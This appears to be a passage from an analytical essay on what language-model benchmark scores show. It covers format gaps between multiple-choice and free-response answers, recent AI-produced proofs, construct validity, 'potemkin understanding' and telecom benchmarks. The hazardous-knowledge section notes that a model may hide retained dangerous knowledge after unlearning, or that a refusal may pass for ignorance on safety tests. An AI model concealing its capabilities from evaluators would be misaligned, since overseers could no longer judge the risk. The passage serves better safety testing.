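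The training may not need to be mathematical. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that rewarding models for good replies to ordinary chat prompts improved their mathematics and code nearly as much as training them on mathematics with checkable answers. Much of the gain in a base model may therefore come from drawing out abilities it already had. The study tested models with long reasoning switched off, so the result may not extend to reasoning models.

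Aggarwal and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction. They produced about 300,000 problems with numerical answers and 350,000 multiple-choice questions on the same topics as the formula problems, then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each set. All figures are percentages except the corrected gap, which is in points and calculated from their scores.

| Training questions | PrincipiaBench | SuperGPQA without options | SuperGPQA with options | Corrected gap | GPQA-Diamond |
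|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.31 | 12.18 | 20.46 | −0.6 | 18.09 |
| Formulas | 29.66 | 33.92 | 45.53 | 5.6 | 43.56 |
| Numbers | 27.34 | 30.28 | 46.10 | 9.8 | 43.50 |
| Multiple choice | 24.96 | 27.87 | 34.74 | −0.4 | 29.29 |

Multiple-choice training helps a model write formulas. It raised the PrincipiaBench score by 13.7 points, about three quarters of the gain from training to write formulas. Aggarwal and colleagues' claim that multiple-choice training provides "little transferable signal" for complex reasoning therefore seems too harsh.

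More surprisingly, multiple-choice training helped little with multiple-choice questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the model trained on 350,000 multiple-choice questions scored 4 points above blind guessing and 14 points below the models trained without answer options. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts, such as working backwards from the options, because these often earned the reward.

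On SuperGPQA, though, the model gained less from seeing the options than the other models did, and its corrected gap is about zero. If those shortcuts had carried over, it should have gained more. It may have learned cues that were specific to the model-written options in its training questions and didn't help elsewhere. Testing it on those options without the questions would help to check this.

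Lucky guesses could also have made the training less effective. If a model guesses blindly on a four-option question, a group of eight answers will contain at least one correct guess about 90% of the time. The update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. This effect should average out over many questions, but it adds noise. A model that has to write out a matrix is much less likely to get it right by chance.

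Combining training sets also worked best without the multiple-choice questions. Training one model on formulas and numbers together gave an average of 29.92% across all the tests, and adding multiple choice lowered this to 28.39%. Averaging the parameters of separately trained models gave better results, 33.23% without the multiple-choice model and 31.95% with it. The experiment used only one base model, with 4 billion parameters, and the differences are small. On PrincipiaBench itself, including the multiple-choice model in the parameter average lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Some loss is also expected whenever a weaker model makes up a third of an average.

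*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) proposes training a model to pick the better of two responses so that it writes better responses of its own to tasks with no single correct answer.

### What models can now derive

All of these trained models are small. The strongest models of late 2026 can derive results that mathematicians had failed to derive for decades, without being given options.

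On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and 27% settle special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most are general proofs. The model also had little help, since almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

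About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. This is a far stricter test of a derivation than comparing its last line with an answer key. The code can still prove a different statement from the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper proves a 1960 conjecture about multiplicities in algebra, but the code proves a corollary of that conjecture.

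On November 24, OpenAI released solutions to two central problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For example, it can find the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with limited materials. The constraints enclose a many-sided shape. The simplex method, a standard way of solving these problems, is usually described as moving along the shape's edges from corner to corner.

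Huiberts explains the history in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough to get from any corner of a shape to any other, where n is the number of flat faces and d the number of dimensions. They are enough for a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions and opposite corners three edges apart. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more. That left the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in n and d is always large enough. OpenAI's model disproved it, and the proof comes with a Lean certificate.

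Before this result, experts disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. A guess had a 50% chance of being right, so the answer alone would have shown very little. The proof shows far more, and searching through examples wouldn't have produced it. Huiberts quotes an AI tool's estimate that the smallest shape in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions.

The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Earlier efficient algorithms could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new algorithm's maximum number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Kalai (2026) adds in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that the same release included a proof of the sunflower conjecture, a famous problem about families of sets. Kalai had organised large online collaborations on the Hirsch problem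 in 2010 and the sunflower problem in 2015–16, but neither problem was solved.

Models available to outside users can also produce new proofs. *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Verdugo, 2026) presents a proof that came out of a conversation with ChatGPT-6 Astra. The result concerns how well one can choose among items that arrive one at a time. Another team posted the same result, with nearly the same approach, the day before Verdugo planned to. *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026) describes AxiomProver, which in some cases took an open problem and produced a complete Lean proof on its own in about 24 hours.

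The First Proof project tests this ability with problems set by working mathematicians. OpenAI entered an internal model in a pilot round in February 2026. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that these problems need complete arguments, unlike competition problems with short answers, and that usually only an expert can tell whether an argument is correct. For the second round, in June, the organisers accepted only publicly available models and paid experts to grade the proofs. A proof passed if a journal would have accepted it with minor revisions. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The best system, which solved six or seven, used the same model but let it consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck. One system solved a problem with a method that the mathematicians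 who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious to carry out.

It is therefore no longer generally true that language models can recognise formulas but can't derive them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have serious worries about how people will use AI, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* they describe it as "remarkably good at proving theorems", both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical writing.

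### Reliability, small models and unstated assumptions

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often an attempt succeeds. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it posted results for about 9% of them and full solutions for about 6%. These were open problems, and a model that solves 6% of them might get nearly every textbook derivation right. But an engineer who wants a formula also needs to know how often the model will present a wrong one as correct, and neither percentage measures that.

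Other announcements disclose even less. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In the second First Proof round, some wrong answers cost almost $1,000, and the systems produced a lot of worthless text along with the successful proofs.

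These achievements, including the proof by OpenAI's strongest model, also show little about small models. After training on formulas, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model still got about half of PrincipiaBench wrong, and the largest WirelessMathLM model failed to write 64% of the full equations in its test. Small models released since then may do much better.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argued that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method for anyone to judge whether the ability extends beyond mathematics, where a program can check the results. The objection has some force for engineering, though it doesn't weaken the proofs. Unlike a theorem, which states all its assumptions, a wireless problem often leaves some of them to the solver, and Lean can't check whether the solver's choices suit the system an engineer has in mind.

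Even in pure mathematics, stating a problem precisely can take a lot of work. Xena mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of the standard library. Engineers rarely specify a system in nearly as much detail.

Reinforcement learning can't fully make up for missing assumptions. In a case like the reflecting surface described earlier, a reward based on the published equation can only teach the model what authors in the field usually assume. That would raise its score on a test drawn from the same papers without making the formula right for other surfaces.

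## What the gap shows about understanding a technical domain

People tend to go straight from a model's high score on questions about a technical field to the claim that the model understands the field. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model picks the right option on most of a test's questions.
2. Where it picks the right option, it could also answer without the options.
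3. A model that can answer the test's questions without options can answer most other questions in the field, including unfamiliar ones.
4. Anyone or anything that can do this understands the field.
5. So the model understands the field.

The format gap is evidence against premise 2. If a model picks the right option on 80 of 100 questions but can write only 50 of the answers, premise 2 is false for at least 30 of its 80 correct picks, assuming the questions and grading are sound. The gap has little bearing on the other premises. For example, a model with no gap may have memorised the test's answers, which would make premise 3 doubtful. A large gap removes one reason for thinking that a model understands the domain, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding.

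Nananukul and Kejriwal tested how much models relied on memory to answer medical exam questions by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, but their accuracy didn't drop much on the rest, which suggests that memory didn't account for much of their scores. However, a model could remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question.

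### Construct validity

Nobody can measure understanding directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of language models as constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl set out the original version in 1955. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several kinds of evidence for it, which can be illustrated with a mechanics test. If every question were about falling stones, the test would lack content validity, because mechanics also covers springs, orbits and collisions. Convergent validity means that people who do well on the test also do well on other tests of mechanics. Discriminant validity means that the scores don't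 track unrelated abilities, such as a knack for spotting the option most like the others. Chandak and colleagues found cues in MMLU-Pro's options, so its scores may have weak discriminant validity.

### Why the inference is safer for people

Multiple-choice and written tests usually rank people in nearly the same order. Rodriguez (2003) combined 56 correlations from 29 studies in which people answered both kinds of question. The correlations varied widely, but their average was close to 1, the highest possible value, when both formats used the same question wording. The average was lower when the written questions differed from the multiple-choice ones, particularly when they were essays.

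These figures include a correction for unreliable tests. Random errors make two sets of scores agree less than the underlying abilities do, so the correction divides the observed correlation r by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities:

r_corrected = r/√(R₁R₂)

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error. If two tests have reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64 and their scores have an observed correlation of 0.68, the correlation corrected for random error is 0.68/√(0.81 × 0.64), or about 0.94.

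Individual studies mostly find that question format makes little difference to what a test measures. In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), Traub and Fisher gave 199 eighth-grade students the same mathematical and verbal questions in three formats. They found little sign that the format mattered in mathematics, and weak evidence that the verbal questions with written answers measured something different. In *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items* (1990), Bennett, Rock and Wang found that a model with a single ability fitted scores on an Advanced Placement computer science exam better than one with a separate ability for each format.

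Two sets of scores can be highly correlated and still differ. Suppose five students score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 with options and 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 without. The correlation is exactly 1, although every student scores 30 points lower without options. So the evidence from people supports using a multiple-choice exam to decide who knows more mechanics, but not to estimate how many of the formulas a student could write, which means Premise 2 can fail for people too.

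It is safer to infer that a person who can choose the right formula can also derive it than to infer the same of a language model, because people's skills tend to develop together. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a year-long course gives students little chance to become good at one format and not the other. A student who can pick the right formula has probably also worked through problem sets, and an examiner can rely on that without testing it.

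Developers can train a model on one skill at a time. *TelecomGPT-R1* reports that reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at diagnosing faults in mobile networks from 49.1% to 85.5%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about telecommunications in general only from 80.8% to 82.5%. A trainee engineer who improved that much at diagnosing faults would probably have learned more about the rest of the subject along the way.

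Medical licensing relies on the same kind of background. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored above the 60% pass mark on questions from the United States licensing exam. To get a license, human candidates also need years of supervised work with patients.

### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Likewise, a student who believes a dropped stone lands at √(gh) will make every landing speed too low by the same factor. A few well-chosen questions can expose such errors. If a model's errors follow other patterns, it could answer those questions correctly and still fail in ways that no person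 would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages.

They define it formally. Let f be an interpretation of a concept, which labels every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l the set that language models can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

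if f is in F_h and f = f* on S, then f = f* everywhere.

So a person who passes the keystone must understand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues show that the keystone also works for models if F_l = F_h, and they conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways humans do. That conclusion is too strong. Even if a model had very strange misunderstandings, the exam would still work if each of them produced at least one wrong answer, because a model with any of them would then fail. An examiner who knows how models go wrong can also add questions that expose those misunderstandings.

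Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, generate new examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing.

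Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that random guessing would score 1. The models actually misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, which is the rate expected if they could classify 45% and guessed at the rest. They generated examples correctly 60% of the time. After the correction for chance, then, they did better at generating examples than at classifying them, which is the reverse of the usual format gap. However, the examples they had to classify, which included poems from recent competitions and Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, were different from the ones they had to generate.

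Another experiment tested whether models apply concepts consistently. A model generated an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, less than 2%. A consistent misunderstanding can't explain GPT-4o's result, because a model that always applied the same wrong rule would classify each item the same way both times.

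The experiments have several weaknesses:

- There is no human score to compare with. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of failures that they think people wouldn't make, but many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in correct metre. For those people, the definition isn't a keystone.
- Whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias is partly a matter of opinion, even among experts.
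- In an automated version, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting failure rate a lower bound. But they also asked models for slightly wrong answers and counted it as a failure if the model didn't catch them later. A careless slip in any of these steps looks the same as a misunderstood concept.
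- The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe those of late 2026.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding it. They simulated harder tests by also requiring correct classifications, but this improved performance on further questions only modestly.

Some evidence about formulas points the other way. When Ran and colleagues altered atmospheric problems so that the standard method no longer applied, some models used it anyway. People often make this mistake too, and an exam written to catch it in students would also catch it in models.

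### An engineer who looks formulas up

Premise 4 is a philosophical claim, and philosophers disagree about what understanding requires. Consider a radio engineer who can't remember the formula for how much strength a signal loses in free space, and looks it up every time. With the distance d in kilometres and the frequency f in gigahertz, the loss in decibels is

L = 20 log₁₀ d + 20 log₁₀ f + 92.45

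If a colleague puts a minus sign in front of the first term, the engineer immediately sees the mistake, because it would mean the signal loses less strength the further it travels. Does the engineer understand the formula?

Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), ties understanding to skill in using a theory. One sign of this skill is that scientists can see a theory's characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, since faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The engineer passes this test, because noticing the minus sign takes the same kind of insight. Forgetting 92.45 hardly matters, since that number depends on the choice of units. If understanding a formula required being able to derive it unaided, a stricter view,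 then the engineer would not qualify, and neither would many people who use formulas competently every day.

Understanding may also come in degrees. Alison Hills describes understanding why something is true as a set of abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one's own, and drawing conclusions about similar cases. On this view, recognition is part of understanding, and the engineer understands a good deal. A model that reliably rejected wrong formulas would also have some understanding, even if it couldn't write the right ones. But we can't tell from a single score which of these abilities produced it.

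Linguists and psychologists also distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language, where tired or distracted speakers make mistakes in grammar they know well. A failed answer therefore doesn't always mean that knowledge is missing. The engineer, for example, does fine with a handbook open. In the clinical study by Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, the larger model rarely failed once it had both the formula and the patient's values, so when it failed without them, the cause wasn't an inability to apply the formula. But the distinction can be used to excuse any failure, so a claim of hidden competence is only worth making if the competence shows up under some condition, such as a hint, a reference book or more time to reason.

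All of these views can credit the engineer with understanding, but that isn't a reason to credit a model whose only achievement is a high multiple-choice score. The engineer judged a single formula that might have been wrong. Chandak and colleagues' tests of Qwen models showed that picking the best of four options is easier. A model would be more like the engineer if it could say whether a single formula is right and explain what would go wrong if it weren't.

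### Does a model know telecommunications?

People in the telecommunications industry have drawn opposite conclusions about what models know, based on different tests. *TeleQnA* (Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues, 2023) concluded that models could rival working professionals in telecommunications knowledge. But Louis Powell, GSMA's director of AI initiatives, said in the March 2026 announcement of an industry programme that "AI does not yet speak telco" (GSMA, 2026).

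TeleQnA has 10,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 wrote them from standards, research papers and glossaries, and people then checked them. GPT-4 got 74.91% right and GPT-3.5 got 67.29%. Thirty professionals, who answered ten questions each without looking anything up, got 64.86%. Because they answered so few questions, their score has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. GPT-4's lead over them is therefore probably real, but GPT-3.5's smaller lead may be due to chance.

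The comparison also undermines the test as a measure of understanding. The professionals work in different specialities, including standardisation, signal processing and optical networks, and the questions covered all of these fields. Someone who designs optical networks can easily get a third of such questions wrong. A score of 65% therefore doesn't show that the professionals are poor engineers, or that GPT-4, which scored 75%, is a better one.

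One question asks what EIRP stands for. The correct answer is "Equivalent Isotropic Radiated Power", and the distractors swap in words such as "Infrared", "Radio" and "Propagation". Suppose we count how many options contain each word, then score each option by adding the counts for its words. The correct answer scores 11 and the others score 10, 7, 10 and 10, so the convergence trick of picking the highest-scoring option works here. In free response, an engineer might well write "effective isotropic radiated power", which is also common, and a strict grader would reject it.

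Another question is how many eigenmodes, or independent signal paths, a channel can support with nt transmit antennas and nr receive antennas. The options are nt, nr, min(nt, nr) and max(nt, nr), and the correct answer is min(nt, nr). It can be derived in one step, because the number of independent paths is the rank of the channel's nr × nt matrix, and a matrix's rank can't exceed its smaller dimension. TeleQnA's explanation field only repeats the answer.

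Ahmed, Piovesan and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Intelligence in Large Language Models for Telecommunications*, gave four small models the TeleQnA questions with and without the answer options. However, they graded the free responses by how many words and phrases matched the key, so the results don't measure the difference in accuracy between the two formats. If the key is min(nt, nr), this method scores the wrong answer max(nt, nr) much higher than the correct answer "whichever number of antennas is smaller".

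Colle, Sana and colleagues (2025), in *TeleMath*, removed the options and asked for numerical answers. They avoided formulas because these are harder to grade and engineers mostly need numbers. One problem asks for the maximum data rate of a channel with a bandwidth of 5 MHz and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise. The solver has to know Shannon's formula, C = B log₂(1 + SNR), and calculate 5 × log₂ 101, which is about 33.29 megabits per second. The best open model in 2025, Qwen3-32B, got 69.51% of the 500 problems right.

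In October 2025, GSMA (2025) published results that put these two tests beside TeleYAML, in which a model turns an operator's request into a configuration file for a 5G network. These are GPT-5's scores:

| Test | Task | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | Pick an option | Exact match | 82.51 |
| TeleMath | Calculate a number | Exact match | 70.27 |
| TeleYAML | Write a configuration | A model gives 1 to 10 points | 27.07 |

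The questions differ in each row of the table, and the last score isn't a percentage of correct files, so the scores don't establish a steady decline from recognising to doing. Powell, in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*, takes the low TeleYAML scores to show that models can't yet turn requests into valid configurations. That may be right, but most models scored between 25 and 30, whatever their size. On TeleQnA and the fault-finding test TeleLogs, leading models scored 70 to 80 and many small ones below 30. A test of configuration skill should separate strong models from weak ones at least a little. Perhaps the task was too hard for all of them, or perhaps the requests left out details that the reference files contained, just as the questions in WirelessMathBench may have left out notation.

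Averages can hide this weakness. GPT-5 averaged 65.55 over GSMA's five tests, and would have averaged 75.17 without TeleYAML. The more recent *TelecomGPT-R1* results come from seven tests that don't include TeleYAML. The largest *TelecomGPT-R1* model averaged 89.6% on them, with 91.2% on TeleQnA and 82.4% on TeleMath. These scores are impressive for a 27-billion-parameter model, but an operator can't tell from them whether it can configure a network.

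The *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*, a later set of scores for nine models from January 2026, allows a rough check of convergent validity. The correlation between TeleQnA and TeleMath scores is only 0.12 across all nine models, but 0.93 without GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini did nearly as well as the best model on TeleMath but got only 52.2% on TeleQnA, far below much smaller models, which looks more like an answer-formatting problem than a lack of knowledge. The other eight models averaged about 80% on TeleQnA and 33% on TeleMath, so the two tests can rank models similarly and still give very different impressions of how much the models know.

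TeleMath scores depend heavily on the setup. GPT-5.2 scored 39% in January, although the older GPT-5 had scored 70.27% in October. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, and sampling error can't account for a 31-point drop, even though the January run used only 100 questions. In *Questions about this leaderboard*, a user called htkong asked why GPT-5's scores differed between two Open Telco leaderboards.

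Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TeleCom-Bench*, tested eight models on tasks from the operation of real networks. Most scored above 90% at recognising what an operator wanted and picking out details such as places and times. According to the paper's summary, accuracy fell to "approximately 30%" when models had to generate a solution to a fault, but that was the best model's score. The average was 14% and the lowest was 4.67%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models are competent at diagnosis but fail at the work of a field engineer.

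The paper calls the drop from diagnosis to solution an "Execution Wall" and describes it as universal, but it defines the wall as a gap of more than 50 points, and only two of the eight models have one that large. The grading probably widens the gap as well. A solution counted only if it exactly matched the reference, which came from a repair or adjustment that had worked on a live network, so other solutions that might also have worked were marked wrong. Some models also got no credit for advice they gave in ordinary sentences instead of using the available tools. An operator couldn't run such advice automatically, but a technician might find it useful.

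The claim that a model knows telecommunications is true in some senses and unproven in others. By late 2025, the best models could recognise most facts in the field and do many of its calculations. They seemed poor at configuring and repairing networks, though the tests probably understated their ability. None of these tests required a derivation. *TelecomGPT* (2024) warned that a model with extremely high multiple-choice accuracy might still fall short in practical applications, and nothing since has contradicted this.

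### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Developers and governments also want to know whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a dangerous pathogen. Asking the model for detailed instructions would be risky, so testers often use multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. One widely used set from 2024, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, is meant as an indirect measure of dangerous knowledge.

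A high multiple-choice score can overstate the danger, because a model may recognise a correct statement without being able to produce it, let alone put a whole procedure in the right order, and because practical work also takes skills that no written test covers. A model may also be more dangerous than a low score suggests if it refused to answer, failed to follow the answer format, or knows things the questions didn't cover. Understating the danger is the worse mistake in a safety decision, so a low score shouldn't count as reassurance on its own.

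Multiple-choice scores are also hard to interpret after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Suppose a model gets 70% on a four-option test of that knowledge before unlearning and 25% afterwards. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped using it on questions that look like the test. To tell the difference, testers can retrain the model briefly on related material that doesn't contain the tested answers. If the score recovers, the model still had the knowledge.

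Even the target of 25% can be misleading. If a model can score 35% from the options alone, then one that had lost all the relevant knowledge but kept its general test-taking skills should still score about 35%. A score of 25% would suggest that unlearning had also damaged something else, such as the model's ability to compare options on that subject. A model that still scores 35% may no longer be able to produce any dangerous information. Free-response tests have no options to hint at the answer, but a refusal can still look like ignorance, so testers need to check what the model can do when it isn't refusing.

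### What each score supports

The table gives the strongest claim that each type of score supports, assuming sound questions and accurate grading.

| Score | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The model can tell the key from these distractors this often, partly by luck |
| Multiple choice, corrected for chance | It does this much better than a blind guesser |
| Choices-only accuracy | The options alone reveal at least this much |
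| Judging one formula at a time | It can accept correct formulas and reject these wrong ones without knowing that a correct one is present |
| Calculated number | It can get the right value for these inputs |
| Free-response formula | It can produce the formula, possibly from memory |
| Derivation with every step checked | It can justify the formula from the stated assumptions |
| Problems with changed conditions | It can adapt its method to these changes |
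| Configuration or repair tested on a network | It can do this job on this kind of network |
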